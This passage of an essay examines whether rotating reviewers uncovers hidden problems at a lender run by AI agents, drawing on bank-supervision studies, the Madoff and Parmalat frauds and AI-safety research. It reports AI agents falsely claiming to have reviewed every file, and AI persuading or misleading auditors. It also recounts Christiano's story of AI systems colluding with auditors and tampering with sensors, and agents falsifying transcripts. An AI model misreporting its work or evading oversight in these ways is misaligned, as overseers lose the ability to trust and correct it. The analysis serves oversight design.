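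Much of the disagreement came from the weight examiners gave to the quality of a bank's management, which is the most subjective part of the rating and on average counted for about half of the overall verdict. Examiners also differed in how they weighted more objective components, such as capital adequacy, so two examiners could agree on every component and still reach different conclusions.

Even so, the examiners' judgement added information. Agarwal and colleagues isolated the part of each rating that the bank's observable figures could not predict, and found that it predicted changes in the later performance of loans the bank had made before the examination. An examiner can't have caused an old loan to go bad, so this part of the rating probably reflects something he noticed. The examiners' ratings also outperformed a simple formula, and moderately limiting their discretion improved the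 predictions further. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners' doubts about management led to an unsatisfactory rating before the collapse, even though every other component was satisfactory.

The same test could apply to any new reviewer. A new verdict counts as a discovery if it predicts something the reviewer could not have caused, or if it rests on a fact the previous reviewer can check. Otherwise it may only reflect a difference in temperament, and if an organization rotates reviewers every year, its ratings will rise and fall for no good reason.

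Bank examiners form their opinion of management partly by meeting the managers. Reviewers at the lender run by AI agents could judge only from the agents' messages and reports. They would probably still disagree, but their disagreement would be less informative. This is an inference from the bank studies, and nobody has measured it.

### Loosening ties without adding facts

The GAO also hopes that rotating case managers at the FDIC will make them more willing to act. The FDIC already rotates the examiners who lead examinations of large banks, and at small banks it bars an examiner from leading more than two in a row. But it set no such limit for certain case managers, who make important decisions about a bank's supervision and could stay with the same large bank for years.

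According to American Banker, the GAO was worried in 2024 because examiners had reported potentially inappropriate informal meetings between case managers and banks. Several had also said that managers overrode their assessments of a bank's condition without consulting the examination team or giving adequate support. The GAO argued in a 2026 letter that rotation would help make decisions to escalate a concern "independent and evidence-based".

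In the overridden assessments, an examiner had already reached a conclusion that a superior set aside. A new case manager may let the conclusion stand but adds nothing to it. Case managers do not always work on site, so they are the closest people in this evidence to reviewers who see only records. But they rely on reports from colleagues who have visited the bank, and the reviewers of the AI-run lender have no such colleagues.

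### The detection ceiling

Attention and independence both affect how much of the available evidence a reviewer uses. A short calculation shows how much these two qualities can help when several reviewers read the same records.

Let t be the share of hidden problems that left a trace, and let f be the chance that a reader notices a given trace and acts on it. One reader then finds a share t × f of the problems. A second reader can add only the traces that the first one missed. A trace escapes one reader with probability 1 − f, and it escapes n readers who work separately with probability (1 − f)^n. Together, n readers find

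t[1 − (1 − f)^n].

As n grows, (1 − f)^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches t, the detection ceiling. If 30% of problems leave a trace and each reader catches half of the traces, the first reader finds 15 problems in every 100. The second adds seven or eight, the fifth adds about one, and the total never exceeds 30 however many readers follow.

The result is very different if each reviewer gathers separate evidence from outside the organization. The right-hand column below assumes that each of these reviewers also finds 15% of the hidden problems, but that every problem can be found and that one reviewer missing a problem doesn't make the next more likely to miss it. Five reviewers together then find 1 − (1 − 0.15)^5, or 56%, of the hidden problems.

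| Number of reviewers | Share found from the same records | Share found from independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 23% | 28% |
| 5 | 29% | 56% |
| 10 | 30% | 80% |

The first reviewer does equally well in both columns, so an organization that has only ever had one reviewer cannot see the difference. Even if outside evidence were much weaker and each independent reviewer found only 5% of the problems, seven of them together would pass the 30% ceiling. The 56% is a best case, however, because outside evidence can also have a ceiling. For example, five reviewers who telephone the same dishonest borrower may all hear the same lie.

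A new reviewer raises f but doesn't change t. As a rough guide, if a newcomer catches 18% more than a familiar reader would, which is Jin and Lee's upper estimate, f rises from 0.5 to 0.59, and one reader finds about 18 problems in 100 instead of 15. Looser ties also raise f. Suppose reviewers notice 80% of the traces but report only five-eighths of what they notice, so f is again 0.5. If rotation persuaded them to report everything they notice, one reader would find 24 problems, but 70 of the 100 would still be impossible to find in the records.

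The formula overstates the benefit of repeated reading because it treats all traces as equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that half the traces are obvious and each reader catches 90% of them, while the other half are obscure and each reader catches 10%. The first reader still catches half the traces on average, and so still finds 15 problems in 100. But five readers together find 21 instead of 29, because they keep catching the same obvious traces.

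The ceiling also applies only to the current records. If a loan defaults next year, the default may add an entry that any reader would notice. But at the AI-run lender, an agent can postpone that entry for years by repeatedly renewing the failing loan.

On the Argentine figures, a successor had to find between a quarter and a half of hidden problems before an officer would do better to confess. A single reader who finds 15% falls short. An endless series of readers would find 30%, which is enough only if exposure harms the record-keeper more than about 3.3 times as much as confession. Adding reviewers therefore does little for deterrence when the limit on what they can find together is low.

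### Madoff and the contradictions that examiners left open

Bernard Madoff's investment firm sent clients statements of share trades that had never taken place. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, examined the firm in 1992, 1994, 2004 and 2005, but the fraud lasted until December 2008. The SEC's inspector general then hired outside experts to assess the examinations. *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009) presents their findings, mainly on the 2004 and 2005 examinations, which a Washington office and a regional office carried out separately.

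Traces of the fraud were visible, so the detection ceiling does not explain why one team after another missed it while reading the same false records. Press articles in 2001 had raised serious doubts about the firm. A complaint in 2003 and a referral in 2004, both from highly credible sources, gave specific reasons to think that Madoff might not be trading at all. The examiners also found numerous contradictions themselves, and they closed the examinations with many of them unresolved. In the formula, t was high enough and f was close to zero.

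A second team did not help much because, like the first, it lacked staff with the expertise to recognize signs of fraud, and the examiners did not understand how Madoff's firm carried out and settled its supposed trades. The formula assumes that each reader has an independent chance of noticing a trace, but two teams with the same gaps in their knowledge are closer to one reader who reads twice. The concern would be stronger if an agency used copies of one AI model as reviewers.

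Neither team tried to obtain trading data from an independent source. The outside experts examined the account statements of "feeder funds", which passed their own investors' money to Madoff. They compared the trades and shareholdings on the statements with the volumes his firm had actually cleared and the shares it held at the central depository, and concluded that such a comparison would probably have exposed the fictitious trades. The examiners did not contact Madoff's clients either, although several were funds that the SEC regulated. One team believed it might face legal liability if it called the feeder funds.

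Madoff's case is therefore poor evidence that records can leave a careful reader helpless. It better shows that outside data can settle a reader's suspicions. A contradiction in a file may have an innocent explanation, and a confident manager can usually offer one, but a mismatch between a depository's share count and the clients' statements is much harder to explain away. The experts recommended that examiners always verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party, and the SEC's examination office accepted this and their 36 other recommendations.

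### Parmalat and the auditor who stayed on

Italy went further than partner rotation and required listed companies to change their audit firm after nine years. Parmalat, a dairy group near Parma, did so in 1999, replacing the Italian arm of Grant Thornton with Deloitte & Touche as its main auditor. The group collapsed in December 2003 after one of the largest accounting frauds in European history.

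The rule replaced the parent company's auditor, but the old auditor, Grant Thornton, continued to audit some subsidiaries, including Bonlat, a finance company in the Cayman Islands. Bonlat's accounts showed about €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America, supported by a forged letter in the bank's name. For that part of the business, the new auditor, Deloitte, saw a total that Grant Thornton had already approved.

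Deloitte, the new auditor, did eventually act on a trace of the fraud, but more than four years after taking over. In the autumn of 2003 it declined to vouch for the value of Parmalat's stake in a Cayman fund called Epicurum, which added to investors' doubts about the group. The missing billions came to light that December, when Bank of America said that Bonlat's account did not exist.

Parmalat is weak evidence that compulsory rotation fails, though it is often cited as proof, because the auditor directly responsible for the largest false asset never rotated. Deloitte might have done no better if it had seen Bonlat's accounts, since a new reviewer has no special ability to recognize a good forgery. But the case does show that a rotation rule needs to cover every part of an organization where someone could place a false record, including the parts whose results the main reviewer sees only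 as a total.

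## How records change when one AI-run organization writes them all

The detection ceiling depends on how many hidden problems leave a trace. At an ordinary bank, many traces exist because several people write about the same event without consulting one another. The loan officer notes that the furniture maker's orders are slow, a cashier records a late payment, and a colleague takes the minutes of the credit committee. An officer who wants to hide the trouble controls only her own records. At the lender run by AI agents, either a single system writes all of these documents or several copies of one model write them using shared notes.

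This could reduce the share of problems that overseers can find, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. Nobody seems to have measured what share of problems leave a trace in an AI-run organization, so the evidence is indirect and covers narrower questions, such as how often agents misreport their own work and whether experienced people recognize documents that AI has altered.

### Two texts from 2021

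Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) described overseers in this position several years before AI agents could do much office work. In this speculative fiction, machine-learning systems take over factories, investment and auditing. Early on, a factory colludes with its auditors and produces an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. People easily fix this by penalizing systems whenever a later correction exposes a false figure, and by adding cameras, sensors and auditors of the auditors. But machines also build the sensors and keep the new records, and the economy becomes too complicated for people to check. Eventually people can only find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons by asking another machine-learning system, and the reports don't show it when the checks finally break down.

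Christiano calls the story informal, and he deliberately made the technical problem harder than he expected it to be, so the story is a warning rather than a forecast. By the end of the story, rotating the human overseers would achieve nothing, because every new overseer would have to rely on the same machines for information.

That December, the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, stated the problem more exactly in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine whatever has happened. The model has information about the tampering that the people watching the footage lack. The research problem is how to train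 the model to report the information it has about events off camera.

At the lender, the loan file takes the place of the footage. An agent that keeps renewing a failing loan may have information that the borrower can't pay, while the file shows a loan in good standing. A reliable way to get that information from the agent would help even reviewers who work only from the file. But *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes finding one as an open problem, so reviewers can't yet count on having it.

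### One author for every document

A false story in a set of records consists of many details, and each one can contradict something else. Suppose the story needs m details, and each has a probability e of producing a contradiction. If the slips are independent, the chance that the story leaves at least one trace is

1 − (1 − e)^m.

To use invented numbers, suppose a loan officer and two colleagues try to keep 50 false details straight, with a 2% chance of a slip on each. They will slip at least once, and so leave a trace, 64% of the time. A system that writes all 50 from one stored version of events might have only a 0.2% chance of a slip on each, and would leave a trace 10% of the time. But if the fabrication grows to 1,000 details, even this system will leave a trace 86% of the time, so large frauds remain hard to keep consistent. At the other extreme, an agent could hide the furniture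 maker's bad news by leaving out one phone call, but a human officer could do that just as well.

*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how consistent AI-made documents are and how well people spot their errors. The researchers started with 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar documents from one consenting person. AI coding agents produced 134 altered files by replacing that person's identity with those of three fictitious loan applicants, leaving all amounts, dates and balances unchanged. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's package. The researchers asked them to look for problems, including doubts about authenticity, but didn't tell them about the alterations.

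Of the 132 judgements returned, 14 (10.6%) cited a real sign of the alteration. All 14 cited mismatched identifiers, such as two different account numbers in one statement. Reviewers also thought some pages looked edited, but the features they pointed to were also in the originals.

In 101 of the 132 files (about 77%), an identifier conflicted with another in the same file or elsewhere in the package, and the researchers had knowingly left these conflicts in place. The reviewers caught roughly one in seven of these files. They reported 39% of the contradictions that lay within a single file and 6% of those that appeared only when files were compared.

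The agents often made mistakes, so these results don't support the idea that AI already produces fully consistent records. Software that compared every account number might have caught many of the mismatches, but it would also have flagged honest applicants with several accounts. Ren and colleagues didn't test a fully consistent package, so nobody knows what the reviewers would have found in one. The sample is also tiny, each reviewer saw a different package, and no package contained genuine files for comparison. The researchers work for a company that develops tools for detecting document fraud.

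AI is worse at imitating documents with built-in security features. Vinogradov (2026) found in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that publicly available image generators could imitate the surface of identity documents but not the structural and forensic features that mark a real one. Ordinary business notices have fewer such features. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) warns that familiar formatting can make a fabricated notice look routine, and advises recipients to check the issuer and the underlying record through an authenticated channel.

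Forensic tests help with documents that supposedly come from someone else, such as a bank statement or a borrower's contract, but much less with the lender's own records. If an agent writes a false entry in the lender's ledger, an expert will correctly conclude that the entry is authentic, because the lender did produce it.

### Reports of work that no agent did

Agents also produce false records about their own work, often during ordinary tasks. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting such reports, compares whether the agent completed the task with whether its final report claims that it did. The report is unfaithful if it claims success when the agent failed, but not if it admits the failure.

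*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents review files. The researchers gave 12 models from seven developers up to five tasks, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or auditing a billing service's code. In each task, the files were short enough for every model to take in all of them at once. The researchers used a very lenient test, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the agent.

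Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

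Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but a reader of their reports would know that someone still had to check the rest. If an agent at the lender writes that it examined 28 of 40 borrowers' accounts, a reviewer can ask about the other 12, but if it writes that it examined all 40, the file no longer shows that any were skipped.

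These rates shouldn't be applied to AI work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Their measure also doesn't show whether the models intended to mislead. They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful without checking whether the agent did the work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model and reported reducing them by rewarding admissions of failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

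Developers acknowledge in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's behaviour and risks, that models can misreport their own work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This figure doesn't show how often an ordinary session contains a false report, because it is a share of misaligned episodes only.

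A false report spreads when other agents rely on it. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file. But when they left a review incomplete, they failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

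If an agent at the lender examined 28 accounts but reported 40, the false figure could spread through the records in the same way as the misread valuation date. At an ordinary bank, agreement between documents is some evidence that a claim is true, because several people may have checked it separately. Here the other documents copy the first agent's claim, so their agreement adds no evidence. The formula for contradictions doesn't apply either, because it assumes that slips are independent.

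### Explanations that outrun the reader

A reviewer who notices a trace will usually ask about it, and a good enough answer can persuade her to drop the matter. Madoff's examiners heard explanations only from humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy before and after the conversation.

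AI moved people 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and stood to win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

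AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

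Suppose a reviewer asks the lender why a property valuation is dated after the loan it was meant to support. An agent could immediately send a 300-word reply containing a dozen plausible factual claims, each of which would take her longer to check than it took the agent to write. Hackenburg and colleagues include people who audit AI systems among those a misaligned system might try to persuade.

However, their participants were online volunteers, not auditors, and they discussed public policy with no files to consult. A bank examiner can ignore an explanation and ask for the signed valuation. The experiment with shorter, slower messages also suggests that reviewers could take the easy precaution of limiting the length of an answer and requiring a source document for every claim in it. Nobody has shown that this works in a review, but it would at least reduce the number of claims to check.

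Rotation may help here as well. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered a follow-up survey. A persuasive answer only has to convince the reviewer until she signs her report, but a successor who arrives the next year will not have heard it. He can ask the question again, provided her notes record her original doubt.

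An organization could also tailor its explanation to each reader, perhaps with accounting detail for an accountant and technical detail for an engineer. The evidence that tailoring makes AI more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalization had only small effects. Tailoring could also expose an organization that is hiding something, because reviewers who receive different explanations can compare them.

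### The organization remembers its reviewers

When an examiner leaves an ordinary bank after five years, some of the staff who knew his habits have left too. An AI-run lender could keep every question its examiners asked, every file they opened, and the answers that ended each discussion. The next examiner starts with a handover file. If the lender's agents wrote it, she is relying on the lender's account of her predecessor's doubts about it.

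This imbalance could reduce the number of traces even if the agents never study their reviewers. In Christiano's story, people penalize the systems for every fraud they discover, and the systems learn to avoid whatever people would later recognize as fraud. An operator that retrains its agents after each critical review might have a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer finds two of the five traces among the lender's 20 troubled loans, both late accounts from borrowers. After retraining, the agents might make better loans, or they might make equally bad loans but chase borrowers to send their accounts on time. In the second case, the next 20 troubled loans would leave three traces, and the ceiling would fall from 25% to 15%. A reviewer who saw only the records could then think the agents were making better loans.

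Banks with human staff already prepare for particular reviewers, as the American banks did when they adjusted some of their reports before federal examiners arrived. But there is little evidence on how much an AI system would gain from a longer memory. A result from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that records of past encounters may be less useful than they seem. Forty-three of the debaters received transcripts of their earlier conversations, marked to show how much each had changed the other person's view, along with what the AI would have said instead. After about eight hours with this material, they were one point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI systems might learn more from such records than people do, but the experiment didn't test that.

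Reviewers can correct part of the imbalance by keeping their own files of questions, answers and copied documents, and handing them directly to their successors. Each successor will then also know what earlier reviewers asked and what the lender told them.

### AI tools with the same blind spots

Reviewers who receive more records than they can read will probably use AI to read them. That AI may accept the same errors the organization's agents made.

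*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so the paper looks only at questions that both models got wrong. In one set of 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models guessing independently among them would have agreed a third of the time. They agreed 60% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

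Suppose the lender's agents sort loans into four risk categories and get 100 wrong, and the reviewer's model also misjudges 50 of those. If the model chose among the three wrong categories at random, it would match the agents' mistake on about 17 loans. At the 60% rate, it would match on 30, and the reviewer would think she had independent confirmation of those 30 ratings. The model would flag the other 70 loans, so it would still be useful.

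Kim and colleagues found the same weakness when one model graded another's answers. The grader marked wrong answers as correct when the grader would have made the same mistakes, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. In outline it is

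(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show. For example, two models that each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% by chance, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

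Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). The link between similarity and scores remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers.

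Both studies used old models and tests with known answers. Models that make the same mistakes in an exam may not do so when they read a misleading ledger. The experiments by Smyth and colleagues are newer and closer to a reviewer's work, because the agents were asked to review files. All 12 models gave misleading reports in more than half of their incomplete reviews. A reviewer who distrusts the lender's model and buys a tool from another developer may therefore get a second false assurance that every file has been read. The two models might skip different files, which would help somewhat, but she would need a record of which files each one had opened.

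### What the agents' own logs preserve

The work of Smyth and colleagues also gives the best argument that having AI produce the records could make an organization easier to review. They detected each of the misleading reports by comparing it with the agent's activity. Their software recorded every command, result and message, so they could tell which lines of which files had reached the agent. No bank has a comparable record of which pages a loan officer read before rating a borrower. If the AI-run lender kept such logs and gave them to reviewers, more of its problems might leave a trace than at a bank with human staff.

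The study counted only false claims that the logs could expose, so its detection rate is less impressive than it sounds. An agent that opened every file and misunderstood half of them would have passed. The researchers also captured the logs with their own software, whereas an organization's agents may be able to alter the records of their activity. METR found falsified entries in some agents' transcripts after the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

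Even a complete and accurate log covers only what the agents did and what reached them. A reviewer could see from it that no agent had contacted the furniture maker since the spring, which would be a good reason to call the firm, but she could not learn from the log that the firm had lost its largest customer.

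## Access to borrowers, staff and premises

The furniture maker knows it has lost its largest customer, and a reviewer can phone and ask about its orders. She no longer depends on a slip in the records, so the detection ceiling doesn't limit what she can find. But she has to call the right borrower, and the borrower has to tell her the truth. If she calls 30 of the lender's 1,000 borrowers at random, she has about a 37% chance of reaching at least one of the 15 whose troubled loans left no trace. With 100 calls, the chance is about 80%.

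A visit also lets an overseer ask questions she didn't prepare. If the foreman mentions that two workers left in June, she can ask why, then ask the bookkeeper, who may give a different account. Physical facts are also harder to fake than entries in a file. Someone on the site can see whether the building has a roof, while an invoice for roof tiles shows only that somebody billed for them. Lenders already rely on physical facts when they finance buildings, because they release the money in stages as the work advances. *Bank Monitoring with On‐Site Inspections* (2026) found that banks refused more requests for payment from borrowers whose sites had received negative inspection reports. This shows that lenders act on the reports, but not that the reports were right.

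### How much a visit changes an examiner's verdict

The largest body of evidence on visits comes from American bank supervision. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They built a benchmark that predicts the examiner's rating, again from 1 (best) to 5, using the company's previous rating, its financial figures and, if it is listed, data on its shares. The benchmark explained 70 to 80% of the variation in ratings, and they attribute the rest to private information and the examiner's judgement.

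They rounded each prediction to a whole grade and measured how far the examiner departed from it in either direction. The average departure was 0.219 of a grade. If few examiners departed by more than one grade, about one examination in five ended a grade away from the prediction. The average departure was 0.027 of a grade smaller for off-site examinations than for on-site ones. It was 0.033 smaller when the examiner's office was at least 50 miles from the bank than when it was within 25 miles. Examiners who were both far away and off-site departed by about 0.07 less than nearby examiners who visited the bank, a difference of about a third of the average departure.

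These effects are small. A difference of 0.027 means that on-site work changed about 27 verdicts in 1,000 examinations by one grade. But the design leaves out much of what visits contribute. The benchmark includes the previous rating, so if an examiner discovered weak management two years ago and marked the bank down, that discovery now counts toward the prediction. Off-site examiners also have confidential data that banks file with regulators, and they can presumably telephone the bank's managers, so the study compares more access with less. About four in five examinations ended with a rating of 1 or 2, so many visits probably just confirmed that a bank was sound.

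The on-site effect appeared mostly among privately held companies, where outsiders had the least information. It was minimal among listed companies, which publish more and have investors and analysts watching them. The evidence on visits is weaker than the evidence on distance. When Beyhaghi and colleagues compared the same bank under different examiners, the effect of distance persisted but that of on-site work faded. They suggest that too few banks switched between the two kinds of examination for the test to detect it.

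A departure from the benchmark also doesn't prove that the examiner was right. At one point during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, ratings were on average 0.28 of a grade more lenient than the benchmark predicted, although few banks were then healthier than their figures suggested. When an examiner rated a bank one grade more leniently than predicted, its non-performing loans the following year were higher by 0.1% of its assets, compared with an average of 1.3%. If the examiner had learned good news on a visit, we would expect fewer non-performing loans, although the leniency may also have encouraged the bank to take more risk. Some departures also come from the examiner's temperament. An examiner who was a full grade harsher than predicted at other banks was about a quarter of a grade harsher at the next one.

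A close match between ratings and figures does not show that the figures are true. If a bank's accounts were false and the examiner believed them, her rating would still closely match the one predicted from those accounts. Reviewers who see only the records of an AI-run lender might therefore produce highly predictable ratings, but that would not show whether the loans were sound.

### What banks did after inspectors came

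Three European studies avoided the problem of judging the examiner's rating by measuring how banks behaved after an inspection. In all three, however, the inspectors did more than observe.

Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*, followed 81 large euro-area banks from 2020 to 2024. Supervisors had inspected the commercial property loans of 22 banks on site and had reviewed another 15 banks from their desks. The remaining 44 served as a comparison. The outcome was each bank's coverage ratio for commercial property loans, which is the amount set aside for losses as a share of non-performing loans.

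After an on-site inspection, the coverage ratio rose by about 12 percentage points relative to the comparison banks. The increase reached almost 20 points after six quarters and lasted for about two years. After a desk review, the ratio rose by 9 points in the first quarter and 12 in the second, but the increase was then indistinguishable from zero. The inspectors had found outdated property valuations and banks that did too little to rotate and supervise their appraisers.

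Inspected banks and banks under desk review differed in other ways besides the visits. Teams independent of the bank's regular supervisors spent up to three months on each inspection, and the ECB then sent the chief executive a list of measures to take. Inspected banks received an average of 13.5 measures, and supervisors classed 60% of them as high or very high severity. Banks under desk review received an average of 5.1, of which 28% were that severe. Supervisors also chose which banks to inspect according to risk, so Jo and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than proof of cause.

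Part of the increase probably came before the inspectors had reported anything, since the coverage ratio was already 9 points higher in the quarter when they arrived. Jo and colleagues say that some banks start to fix weaknesses after the opening meeting, when they learn what the inspectors will examine. This resembles the threat of a successor, because the bank is acting on what someone is about to find.

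Italy provides a better test because banks had no time to prepare. In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (2019), Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues studied inspections of small mutual banks between 2010 and 2017. The Bank of Italy did not tell these banks that it had chosen them or when the inspectors would come. In an average year, a computer program ranked 143 eligible banks, but the Bank of Italy had enough staff to inspect only 77. The other 66 formed the comparison group. Passalacqua and colleagues argue that the choice among eligible banks was as good as random.

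In the first quarter after an inspection, banks increased the stock of loans they classified as bad by about 3.6%. They had apparently been reporting failing loans as healthy. Much of the inspectors' evidence came from the bank's own paperwork, including loan applications, approvals and emails with borrowers, which banks do not have to send to the regulator in ordinary supervision. The bank had written many of these papers, but not for an inspector, and it had not chosen which ones she would read. At a lender run by AI agents, the same search would turn up messages between the agents. Those might be franker than the monthly report, but the borrowers' emails would be stronger evidence because someone outside the lender wrote them.

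The inspectors also brought their own knowledge. A typical team had three members from Rome, to reduce the risk of capture, and two from the local office, who might already know the firms whose files they were reading. The team leader could not be local. This arrangement combined outsiders' independence with the local knowledge that rotation usually loses.

But the inspectors could order a bank to reclassify a loan, so some of the increase in bad loans came from banks following orders. Access to a bank's emails could show an inspector that a borrower had stopped paying, and her authority let her make the bank reclassify the loan.

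During Portugal's financial rescue, the authorities ordered special inspections of the country's eight largest banking groups. In 2012, independent auditors reviewed loans to construction and property firms one by one, and they could talk to loan officers and seek information directly from borrowers. Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues (2020), in *On-site inspecting zombie lending*, then measured how often banks gave new credit to existing borrowers whose debts exceeded their assets. A bank may lend to such a firm to avoid admitting that the old loan is lost, much as the agents in the earlier example kept renewing a failing loan.

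Bonfim and colleagues compared inspected and uninspected banks that lent to the same firms, before and after the inspections. The inspected banks became 4.4 percentage points less likely to extend more credit to a failing firm in any given quarter, against an average rate of 18%. Because the inspected banks were larger, the researchers repeated the test with the four smallest inspected banks and the four largest uninspected ones, and found a fall of 9.2 points. Lending to failing hotels and restaurants, which the inspectors had not examined, did not change. Giving a reviewer independent access to one department may therefore not improve the others.

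The inspectors told the banks to add a total of €861 million to their loss allowances, but the banks decided for themselves which borrowers to stop lending to. Bonfim and colleagues think the larger allowances removed the motive for new loans, since a bank gains little by hiding a loss it has already recognized. If so, the inspectors changed lending by uncovering the losses and making the banks record them. How much the borrowers contributed is unknown, because the results combine whatever they said with whatever was in the files.

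A second round in 2013 covered other industries, and each bank's usual audit firm did the work under official guidelines. Lending to failing firms fell by 3.7 points, or 4.8 in the comparison of similar-sized banks. The less independent inspectors seem to have had a somewhat smaller effect, but independence may not explain the difference, because the banks had already been through one round and the industries were different.

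Supervisors can also get results without a visit. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) examines actions that Brazil's central bank took after its software had analysed banks' data. The banks then revealed inconsistencies in the risks they had reported and lent less to weaker firms. An article by the same researchers in Financial Forum (2025) attributes this to moral suasion, meaning that banks learned what the regulator thought and became more cautious. So part of what followed the European inspections may have come from official attention rather than anything the inspectors saw. None of these studies ran a clean test, which would give two teams the same powers and time but let only one visit the banks.

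### When no employee knows the work

At the lender run by AI agents, no loan officer has ever met the furniture maker. The human managers read the same monthly report as the reviewer, so in an interview they would mostly paraphrase it. Former staff may know how the lender used to treat its borrowers and which shortcuts it tolerated, but they know nothing about the loans the agents have made since, so interviewing them becomes less useful every year.

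The lender also has fewer people who might come forward without being asked. In a typical year, the Bank of Italy added about seven mutual banks to its inspection plan by hand, for reasons such as a whistle-blower's tip. Without a whistle-blower to tell her where to look, a reviewer learns from interviews only if she asks the right person.

A reviewer can still question people outside the lender. The furniture maker's owner knows how many orders he has, and his timber supplier knows whether he still buys as much wood. An owner who fears that the lender will call in his loan has as much reason to hide his troubles as the lender's agents do, while a supplier with unpaid invoices has less reason to hide them. The reviewer can also ask both for documents, though whether those are authentic is a separate problem.

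These outsiders may use AI agents of their own. Suppose the reviewer emails the furniture maker, and its bookkeeping agent replies that the balance is $310,000 and business is normal. The reviewer can't tell from the reply whether the agent took the balance from the firm's own ledger, which would make it a second record of the debt, or copied it from the lender's last statement, which would only repeat the lender's figure.

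She can reduce this risk by asking about facts that the lender never had, such as how many machines ran last week or when the largest customer last placed an order. She can also ask the owner to answer in person. A visit to the workshop would work as well as it ever did, because she can see whether the machines are running without relying on anyone's records. It would help less with a borrower whose business is mostly software.

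### Questioning an AI agent

The reviewer can also question the lender's agents. There is little direct evidence on how well this works in a review, so what follows is mostly inferred from how such agents operate.

A human loan officer may remember a phone call that she left out of the file. An AI agent starting a new session has only its training, its instructions and whatever earlier sessions stored. If a reviewer asks why the lender renewed a loan in May and the stored material doesn't include the reason, the agent can only reconstruct one from the file the reviewer is already reading. Its explanation may be plausible but unrelated to what happened.

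An agent's answers are more useful as leads. The overseer should give reassurances less weight than admissions, given the false claims that Smyth and colleagues recorded. If an answer conflicts with the ledger, that is evidence that one of them is wrong, even if she can't yet tell which.

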